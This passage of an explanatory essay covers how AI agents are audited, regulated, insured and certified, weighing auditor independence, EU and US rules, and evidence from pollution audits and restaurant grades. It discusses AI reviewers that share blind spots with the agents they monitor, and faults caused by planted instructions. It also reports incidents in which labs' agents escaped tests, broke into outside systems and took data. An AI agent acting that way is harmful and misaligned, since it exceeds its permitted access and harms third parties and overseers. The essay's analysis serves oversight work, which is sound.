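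Ghanem and Al-Bander, two computer scientists at British universities, would replace the yes-or-no label with three grades, each from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI runs on | What evidence the auditor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools and hosting as the agent | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with shared tools or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
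| 2 | An outside firm that the company pays | A different vendor's model and different tools | Signed logs that outsiders witness, so later changes show |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, or fixed rules that anyone can rerun | Records that protected hardware vouches for from the start |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if they use the agent's own model to read the agent's account of its work. If a company will not disclose which model its agent uses, the middle grade cannot exceed 1.

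Their protocol has seven steps. The auditor lists the agent's tools and permissions, works out who pays and instructs whom, compares the two sides' software, grades each important record and tests the agent. A named person, never an AI system, must sign the opinion. The published report includes the three grades and the share of important records with a declared scope, which is a statement of whether the record is complete, what it covers and what it leaves out.

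The middle column is the newest part, and it matters because auditors increasingly use AI. Suppose the agent and an AI reviewer each miss a given kind of fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Both then miss it with probability

p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

If the agent and the reviewer each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault 1% of the time, so the reviewer catches nine in ten of the faults that the agent missed. If their misses are perfectly correlated, both miss the same fault 10% of the time and the reviewer adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, the reviewer catches only half of what the agent missed. The judges in that study were rating text, so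 the figure may not hold for audits, but it is a good reason not to treat nine AI reviewers as nine independent ones.

The researchers then calculate how often different audits would find and report a fault caused by planted instructions:

| Who audits, and with what | Chance that the fault comes to light |
|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family as the agent | 5.9% |
| Outside firm that the company pays, same model family | 8.9% |
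| Internal team, different models plus fixed rules | 51.6% |
| Outside firm that the company pays, different models plus fixed rules | 77.3% |
| Auditor whom a regulator appoints, different models plus fixed rules | 85.9% |

In this table, changing the auditor's software helps far more than changing the auditor's employer. But nobody measured these percentages, and Ghanem and Al-Bander say that they follow from assumptions. The 5.9% assumes that a reviewer from the same model family shares 90% of its misses with the agent, so it catches about 9.9% of what the agent missed, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. An outside firm is assumed to report 90%, and the difference between employers depends entirely on these two guessed reporting rates. Ghanem and Al-Bander also acknowledge that a 2 in one column need not represent as much protection as a 2 in another, which weakens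 the case for taking the lowest.

The scheme is still useful as a set of questions. METR, for example, doesn't fit the first column. It is funded by donations and refuses both money from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees, which makes it more financially independent than a firm paid by its client. But it uses large amounts of free model access from those companies, and developers could withdraw any of the access it has. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should own no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in Anthropic's offices on its computers meets the financial part of that test more clearly than the operational part.

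Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work. Gyges also rejects the comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew with bank supervisors, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

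METR's account of the spring pilot supports part of this criticism. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. Any careful reviewer might do the same, but one who needs the company's goodwill has a reason to judge more claims indefensible. But METR also published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, so it can evidently disagree in public. No one yet knows what would happen to its access after a much more damaging disagreement.

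### What happens when the audited company pays

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. The state required polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits, and the plants chose and paid their auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one.

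Under the new system, the regulator assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid them a fixed fee, and engineers revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The researchers also had plants in both groups measured independently, so they could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions.

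Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, fine solid matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so skill and equipment do not explain the difference.

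The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. But it suggests that Ghanem and Al-Bander's guess of a 90% reporting rate for outside firms may be far too high. If auditors report 7 of every 59 violations, their reporting rate is about 12%, and the 77.3% for an outside firm with good software drops to about 10%.

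Pollution audits in Gujarat were probably an extreme case. A large accounting firm has a reputation to lose and can be sued, and buyers of AI agents may notice failures sooner than a factory's neighbours notice particulates. The 12% figure therefore shouldn't be taken as a forecast for AI audits, but it was measured in a market where the audited company picked and paid the auditor, as with SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1.

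New York City began enforcing a mandatory AI audit in July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers may use software that substantially helps them choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit. The city's rules define independence better than the White House accord does, because they exclude anyone who helped develop or use the tool and anyone with a financial stake in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

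In the narrow test the law requires, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a ratio below which a tool fails, and the auditor does not have to check whether the tool picks good employees.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that the law requires for job applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by having no audit report. Some may not have used such software, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools help "substantially" enough for the law to apply. An employer with a bad audit result could also stop using the tool, or take legal advice that the law does not cover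 it. Outsiders cannot tell which of these reasons explains a missing report.

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a more damaging review of how the city's consumer and worker protection department enforced the law. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, three quarters never reached the right department. Relying on complaints was always likely to fail, because rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part in the decision.

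The bank could copy much of the Gujarat reform without waiting for a law. It could choose the retailer's auditor at random from a list of competent firms, charge the retailer a fixed fee and pay the auditor itself. A second firm could recheck a random tenth of the records, and the bank could drop any auditor whose results the recheck contradicted. The auditor would then have little to gain from pleasing the retailer. But the bank would also have to want an accurate audit, and a bank that could lose a large customer by refusing has its own reason to hope for an unqualified opinion.

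## What laws and public commitments require

The bank could make an audit a condition of doing business, but as of December 2026, almost no law would have required the retailer to get one. Binding AI rules mostly cover developers of powerful models and a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and much of the rest is voluntary.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Testing or audit | Status in December 2026 | After a breach |
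|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Companies that supply or deploy AI for listed uses | The supplier tests and assesses the system before release, usually by itself | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act: most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | The developer evaluates the model, including by attacking it | Binding; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Similar fines; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
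| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | The government tests models for up to 30 days before release | Voluntary | No penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal checks, an outside auditor and board oversight | Voluntary | No penalty |
| US House discussion draft, June 2026 | The largest developers | A licensed outside organisation audits them twice a year | Not law | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
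| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Any organisation that deploys agents | The deployer tests the whole agent, then releases it gradually | Voluntary guidance | No penalty under the framework |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks and other financial firms | Independent testers examine important systems every year | Binding since January 2025 | Orders and penalties from national supervisors |

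### High-risk uses in the EU

The AI Act regulates systems according to their use. Stand-alone systems count as high-risk in fields such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). The provider, meaning the company that develops such a system and supplies it under its own name, must test it before release against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance. The Act doesn't set these thresholds, so the provider decides whether an agent that screens job applicants must be right 90% or 99% of the time.

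For most of the listed uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Outside bodies mainly assess certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. Some deployers, including public bodies and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties do not require deployers to test the system on their own cases.

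But a deployer can become a provider. A company that builds its own hiring agent on a general-purpose model takes on the provider's duties, including testing. A company that turns a general office agent into a tool for ranking applicants may take on those duties too. Where employees build their own agents, a company could become a provider without anyone noticing.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law blog Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as the reasons. Those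 standards are supposed to explain how providers can comply, so there is still no official answer on how much testing is enough.

According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), the amendment left other parts of the Act in place, including its bans on certain practices, its requirements for general-purpose models and most of its transparency rules. If the retailer serves EU customers, its refund agent must therefore make clear that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious. The retailer must also take steps to help its staff understand AI, a duty the amendment softened. But the Act does not list refunds as high-risk, and nothing in it would require the retailer to test the agent before release.

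### The Commission's powers over models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* says that a model must be evaluated before it goes on the EU market. The EU plans to expand its own capacity to evaluate models by 2027.

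Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models. The unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. After a recall, a company whose agent ran on that model would have to switch to another and repeat its tests, even if it had done nothing wrong.

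The first formal requests for information went to more than 30 providers and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

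Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Soares reports that the Commission had already acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software packages.

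### The argument over the research exemption

It is unclear whether the Act applied to these tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as "placing on the market", and that using its powers on unreleased models raises complex questions. The law firm Weil advises that models used only internally are generally outside the Act if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights.

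The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house isn't covered.

The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real companies. But the Act defines such tests as planned trials of a system in its intended use, which does not describe an accidental escape well. The Commission may have a stronger argument under Weil's second condition. OpenAI's agents took private data from Hugging Face, and if any of it concerned people in the EU, the Commission could argue that the model affected their rights. The exemption is also much weaker for any model that was already on the market at the time of the test.

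Even a win for the Commission might not prevent another escape. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer can say it has fixed the problem or moved to another model. Pandit wants regulators to specify the safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem.

Deployers may not be able to rely on the exemption when they run pilots. A company that tries out a hiring agent on real applicants is testing it in real-world conditions, even if it describes the trial as research.

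### Voluntary testing in the United States

The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to test AI agents before deploying them. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also forbids agencies from requiring a licence or clearance.

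The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after other agencies help set up a classified testing process. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Associated Press that this discretion could let the government use the policy against companies it is clashing with (Newsday, 2026). The tests concern national security, especially the ability to carry out cyberattacks, so a model could do well on them and still power an agent that makes ordinary errors, such as refunding the wrong customer.

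On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
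3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation that leaves room for later laws. The accord's third layer is hard to enforce even through public pressure, because the text does not define independence. The audit concerns the developer's controls, so a good result would not show that a customer had set up its agent safely.

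### Compulsory audits in the pending bills

Two members of the House of Representatives, Obernolte and Trahan (2026), propose much stricter rules in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Their discussion draft covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor with a federal licence. The first audit would be due within a year of the law's enactment, and later ones every six months.

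The auditor would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would check whether the developer followed its safety framework and whether that framework was good enough. A senior auditor would sign the report and certify that the organisation had no conflicts of interest. The report would also have to describe any important limits on access, so a developer could not restrict the audit without this being disclosed.

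The draft would partly solve the problem of independence, since the government would write the conflict-of-interest rules and could revoke licences. But the developer would still choose its auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited, unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That might persuade more firms to do audits, but it would remove one of the main reasons to do them carefully, and the threat of losing a licence would have to make up for it.

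The audits would cover catastrophic risks, not ordinary failures by agents. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The deletion at PocketOS fell far below both thresholds. The draft would block state laws on developing models but not those on deploying or using them. Its main provisions would expire after three years.

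Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major congressional proposals, none of which had become law by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The third is Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

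Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that an Illinois law also applies to model development, and that US states control training partly through yearly outside audits. New York City's hiring law is unusual in requiring deployers to get an independent audit, but that audit covers only bias.

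### Rules that reach the deployed agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives the most specific advice on testing a deployed agent. Its January 2026 framework advises organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, to limit an agent's access and independence, make people accountable for it, apply technical controls and tell users what it can do.

IMDA recommends that deployers check before release that an agent completes whole tasks, follows policies, uses its tools correctly and copes with errors. It also recommends repeating tests on varied cases in realistic conditions, and testing agents together if they will work together. Its framework sets no pass mark and does not require an outside audit. Organisations remain responsible under ordinary law for what their agents do.

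Banks and most other financial firms in the EU have firmer obligations. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them to test the computer systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. The testers may be employees or outsiders, but they must be independent. Firms that supervisors select must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems, normally every three years.

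An agent that approves a bank's payments would very likely be subject to the yearly test, although the rules were written for computer systems in general. The rules do not specify how many cases to use or how many times to repeat each one, so a tester used to conventional software might run each case only once.

In Europe, data protection law comes closest to legally requiring the retailer to test its agent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies that handle personal data to test their security measures regularly, and those that don't can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. A regulator could therefore ask whether the retailer had checked that customers cannot get each other's addresses from the agent. This duty does not cover duplicate payments or unfair refusals.

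The AI Act's high-risk rules will come closer to regulating whole agents, because they apply to systems as well as models. But a provider that tests a general hiring agent before selling it cannot test what each customer will add. The Act will require deployers to monitor the complete agent, but not to test it first.

A contract can require what the law leaves out. The bank could ask for test results on the exact version in use, the number of different cases tested, and new tests whenever the model, tools or permissions change. It could also reserve the right to suspend the agent's access to payments if the retailer does not provide this information or run the new tests.

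## The argument that demonstrable responsibility wins business

If the bank puts those terms in its contract, only retailers with good evidence about their agents can send refunds through the bank. Some advocates of testing expect the same in most markets, with careful companies outselling careless ones even where the law doesn't require care.

### The argument and the companies that make it

The strongest version of the argument is that buyers want to give agents important work, such as handling payments and customer records, but can't tell from outside which agents are fit for it. A vendor that can prove its agent is safe will therefore win contracts that an equally good but untested rival loses. Insurers will charge the vendor less, its agents will get through internal approval sooner, and they will cause fewer expensive failures. Over several years, the vendor will build a record that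 no competitor can copy quickly.

The argument that demonstrable responsibility wins business combines five claims: buyers demand proof of responsibility, insurers reward that proof, tested agents reach production sooner, fewer incidents mean lower losses, and reputation lasts. Some could be true and others false, so each needs its own evidence.

Most prominent advocates of this argument sell products or services that it makes more attractive. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC, which wrote the AIUC-1 standard and sells insurance alongside it, started with $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Databricks, whose reports link evaluation to success, sells evaluation and governance software. Schellman, whose chief executive wants stricter rules on independence, sells audits. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that recommends AIUC-1 to companies under pressure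 from customers, contributed to the standard. They may all be right, but they would profit from customers believing the argument even if it were false.

### How a certificate can separate careful firms from careless ones

The theory behind this argument comes from economics. In 1970, George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose half the agents on the market are worth 100,000 dollars to a buyer and half are worth 40,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. A buyer will pay at most the average, 70,000 dollars. If a good agent costs 80,000 to build and test, its vendor loses money on every sale and leaves the market. Only the bad agents remain, and the price falls to 40,000. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, apply the same reasoning to restaurants, where a clean kitchen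 earns its owner nothing extra if diners can't see it.

Michael Spence offered a way out in 1973, using job applicants and their degrees. An employer can't observe ability directly, but a degree can reveal it if less able applicants find one much more costly to get. The same holds for a certificate. It separates careful firms from careless ones only if the extra income it brings, the premium, lies between their costs of obtaining it:

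cost to a careful firm < premium < cost to a careless firm

Certification might cost a careful firm $60,000 because it already has its test records and permission lists. A careless firm would first have to create them and repair its agent, which might cost $200,000.

| Audit and premium | Careful firm | Careless firm | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict audit, premium of 100,000 dollars | Gains 40,000 | Would lose 100,000 | Only the careful firm |
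| Lax audit that cuts the careless firm's cost to 80,000, same premium | Gains 40,000 | Gains 20,000 | Both |
| Strict audit, premium of 50,000 | Would lose 10,000 | Would lose 150,000 | Neither |

The situation in the second row cannot last. Once buyers notice that careless firms hold the certificate too, they stop paying extra for it, and the careful firm gets no return on the 60,000 dollars it spent.

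A careless firm may also gamble by applying without repairing anything. If applying this way costs 60,000 dollars and the certificate brings a premium of 100,000, the gamble pays on average whenever the firm's chance of passing exceeds 60%. Under the old audit system in Gujarat, roughly 88% of the plants that broke the limit for particulates got a clean report. With auditors that lenient, the gamble would earn 28,000 dollars on average. A more valuable certificate also attracts more gamblers. If the premium doubled to 200,000 dollars, a firm would need only a 30% chance of passing to break even, so audits have to get stricter as buyers rely on them more.

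Whether buyers benefit also depends on how the careless firm spends its 200,000 dollars. If the premium rose to 250,000 dollars and the firm spent the money on fixing its agent, both firms would hold certificates and buyers would be better off. Buyers would gain nothing if the money went to consultants who wrote policies and coached staff for interviews.

### Whether buyers ask for proof

SOC 2 is the best precedent. No general law requires software companies to have a SOC 2 report, and they pay accountants for one largely because business customers ask to see it. Buyers have evidently been willing to require outside assurance before they buy, at least for security.

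For agents, most of the evidence comes from vendors' behaviour. In March, a software vendor's blog post, *AIUC-1 Is the SOC 2 for AI Agents* (Aguardic, 2026), reported that the automation company UiPath had become the first platform with an AIUC-1 certificate. Lovable, whose product lets people build software by describing it, followed in August as the first coding-agent platform. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) says the company was trying to win over the procurement teams that approve companies' purchases. About 80% of the people who build with Lovable are not technical, which gives a buyer good reason to want an outside opinion. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the accounting-software company BlackLine announced in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate.

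Companies can still be the first to get the certificate in many categories, so few of their competitors can have it. The announcements show that vendors expect buyers to care about certification, but they are weak evidence that buyers do. Better evidence would be the change in the share of bids a vendor won after certification, compared with the change for similar vendors that were not certified.

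There are also signs of doubt. In *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, Konrad (2025) found that start-up founders had mixed reactions to AIUC's certificate when AIUC launched. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard is where all certifications start, and its claims still have to earn credibility through scrutiny.

Enterprise products had the most blank safety entries in the index by Staufer and colleagues, although one might expect their vendors to publish the most about safety if buyers were already insisting on proof. The blanks suggest that few buyers have demanded public evidence. They do not refute the claim that demonstrable responsibility wins business, because vendors may show their evidence privately, as they usually do with SOC 2 reports.

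A buyer can also demand the wrong proof. If its procurement form requires only "an AI certification", the vendor can buy the cheapest certificate and has no reason to pay for a strict audit. The bank's terms in the previous section would reward careful vendors much more precisely, because they require results on the version in use.

### Whether insurers reward it

Insurers have so far done more to avoid AI risks than to reward companies for reducing them. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that standard forms excluding claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies became available in the United States in January 2026. The forms come from the Insurance Services Office, also known as ISO but unrelated to the body behind ISO/IEC 42001. The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury",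 a category that includes defamation. The insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion covering almost any use of AI for other policies, including those that cover professional errors.

State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made to exclude AI-related damage from coverage, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The approvals do not show how many insurers use the exclusions. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quoted a lawyer who expected insurers to adopt exclusions rapidly and an author of the standard forms who did not know how many had done so. The lawyer also thought some insurers would prefer to charge extra for the risk.

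Other policies don't mention AI, so a company may not find out whether it is covered until a claim is disputed. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

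A blanket exclusion gives a company no reason to test its agents, because it removes cover from careful and careless retailers alike. It could still help the argument indirectly by pushing both to buy separate AI cover from an insurer that examines their agents first. Munich Re and several start-ups sell AI policies, according to PYMNTS, with limits from $2 million to $50 million and premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand a year. Instead of excluding AI, the insurer CFC has explicitly added AI cover to its intellectual-property policy, according to Recamara (2026), in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*.

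AIUC connects insurance to testing most directly. It says audit results determine the price and availability of its cover, with better terms for safer systems (Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed*, 2025). ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get a policy backed by AIUC-1, after a certification process with more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other hostile tests (InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). Stan reports that Lovable's cover comes through the insurance market Lloyd's of London and protects customers who use the certified agent.

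"Better terms" doesn't specify a discount, and a discount alone will seldom cover the cost of certification. A small company that pays 20,000 dollars a year for AI cover could not recover a 60,000-dollar certification cost even if the insurer waived the whole year's premium. The larger benefit would be getting cover at all when an important customer insists on it.

Insurance could also be a better signal than a certificate, because a bad agent should be more expensive to cover. Suppose a vendor promises to pay its customer $500,000 for a serious failure. If a careful vendor's agent has a 2% chance of such a failure each year and a careless vendor's has a 20% chance, the promise costs them an average of $10,000 and $100,000 a year. If the customer will pay $50,000 extra for the promise, only the careful vendor can expect to profit from making it, so the customer can tell the two apart without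 reading any test results. But a start-up with no money can make the same promise and go bankrupt, so the customer needs an insurer to back the promise. The insurer then has to tell the two vendors apart, or it will charge both about $55,000 and drive the careful one away. This is Akerlof's problem again, but the insurer has more expertise than the customer and loses its own money when it misjudges a vendor.

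### Whether tested agents reach production sooner

The most quoted figures on this claim come from Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026). Companies that used evaluation tools put nearly six times as many AI projects into production as those that did not, and companies that used AI governance tools put over 12 times as many. The data come from Databricks customers' use of its platform, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025. The whole report draws on more than 20,000 organisations, and records of use are more reliable than survey answers.

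But the figures are counts of projects, and Databricks describes no adjustment for company size. Suppose large customers have 60 projects each in production and small ones have five, only the large ones buy governance tools, and the tools do nothing. Users of the tools would still have 12 times as many projects in production. Skilled engineering teams probably also put more projects into production and use these tools more, since they know how to build agents and that they should test them.

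Having many AI projects may lead a company to buy governance and evaluation tools, rather than the other way round. Wiley, a Databricks executive, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations start to worry about governance once they have built enough to make them nervous. Databricks nevertheless calls these tools "key drivers" of getting AI into production, but its data cannot show that they are the cause.

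The figures also don't measure speed. To learn whether testing gets agents into production sooner, a large company could give evaluation tools to a randomly chosen half of its teams, then record how long each team took to release an agent and how often the agent failed afterwards. The failure rate matters because a released agent may still not work well. Some respondents to VentureBeat's survey had agents that passed testing and then failed in front of customers.

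The claim could plausibly be true because a team with a fixed set of cases and a good grader can try a new model in an afternoon, while a team without them has to argue about whether the model seems better. This would help most from the second release on, when the team has already built the test environment.

### Whether fewer incidents mean lower losses

The expected saving from testing is the reduction in the chance of a failure multiplied by what the failure would cost the deployer. If tests cut the retailer's yearly chance of a serious address leak from 4% to 1%, and a leak would cost $300,000, the expected saving is $9,000 a year. For a bank whose agent could lose $30 million, the same reduction is worth $900,000 a year. The claim is therefore much stronger for agents with dangerous permissions, provided that tests reduce failures this much. No evidence from real deployments shows whether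 the readiness procedures described earlier do.

Deployers also don't bear all the harm their agents cause. The deletion at PocketOS hurt both the company and the car-rental firms that relied on its software. Unless contracts or courts make a deployer pay for such harm, preventing it is worth less to the deployer than to everyone affected combined.

Rising litigation could change this. Insurance Journal cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found a 978% increase in AI-related lawsuits from 2021 to 2025. But many of these suits have little to do with how an agent behaves. Patent and copyright claims made up 23% of the cases, and testing an agent on refund conversations in a sandbox would not protect a company from a patent claim.

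Ordinary security measures may prevent few AI failures. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company, DLTASKOP, wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk, so the claim suits its business. The percentage also cannot show how many failures the controls prevented, because an attack they stopped would probably never appear in a list of incidents.

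### What certificates did in other markets

Certification of AI agents is too new for anyone to have measured its long-term effects, but economists have studied older certificates and grades.

ISO 9001 certifies a company's system for managing quality, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted the standard with others that had a similar estimated probability of adopting it but did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay also grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, though the total cost of injuries did not.

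This study is the most encouraging evidence for the business argument because it follows companies over time and measures survival and sales, which matter more to an owner than the number of projects. However, matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. A company whose managers were unusually ambitious, or expected a large order, might both seek the certificate and grow. If the large customer required the certificate before ordering, the certificate did help win the business, but the study can't distinguish that case from the others. It also doesn't show that the adopters' products were better.

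Restaurant hygiene grades come closer to a test of the product. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later, the county voted to have restaurants display their grades in the window, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so the main change was that diners could see the results. Jin and Leslie studied inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, and relied on differences in when cities within the county made display compulsory.

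Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5% after the change. Before it, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The county had about 20,000 restaurants with total revenue of $7.9 billion, so 5% was worth roughly $20,000 a year to the average restaurant. They also reported that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

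The third finding has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26. The longer series showed a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994, before the original data began. Illness was already falling when Los Angeles introduced its grades. When the researchers applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same "effect".

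Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions did fall in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rules might also have affected restaurants in neighbouring counties. A further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, reports that adding two earlier years of data removes the evidence of an effect. The critics have the better case, because the outbreak explains the fall even if the grades had no effect.

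Restaurant grades may still have worked in New York City. After the city introduced them, its salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). That study also compares one city with its surroundings, so another change in the city could explain the difference.

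Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which matter most to a business, and had no evidence against them. Diners apparently spent more at restaurants with good grades, whether or not the grades reduced illness. A vendor of agents could likewise profit from a certificate that does little to protect its customers from failures.

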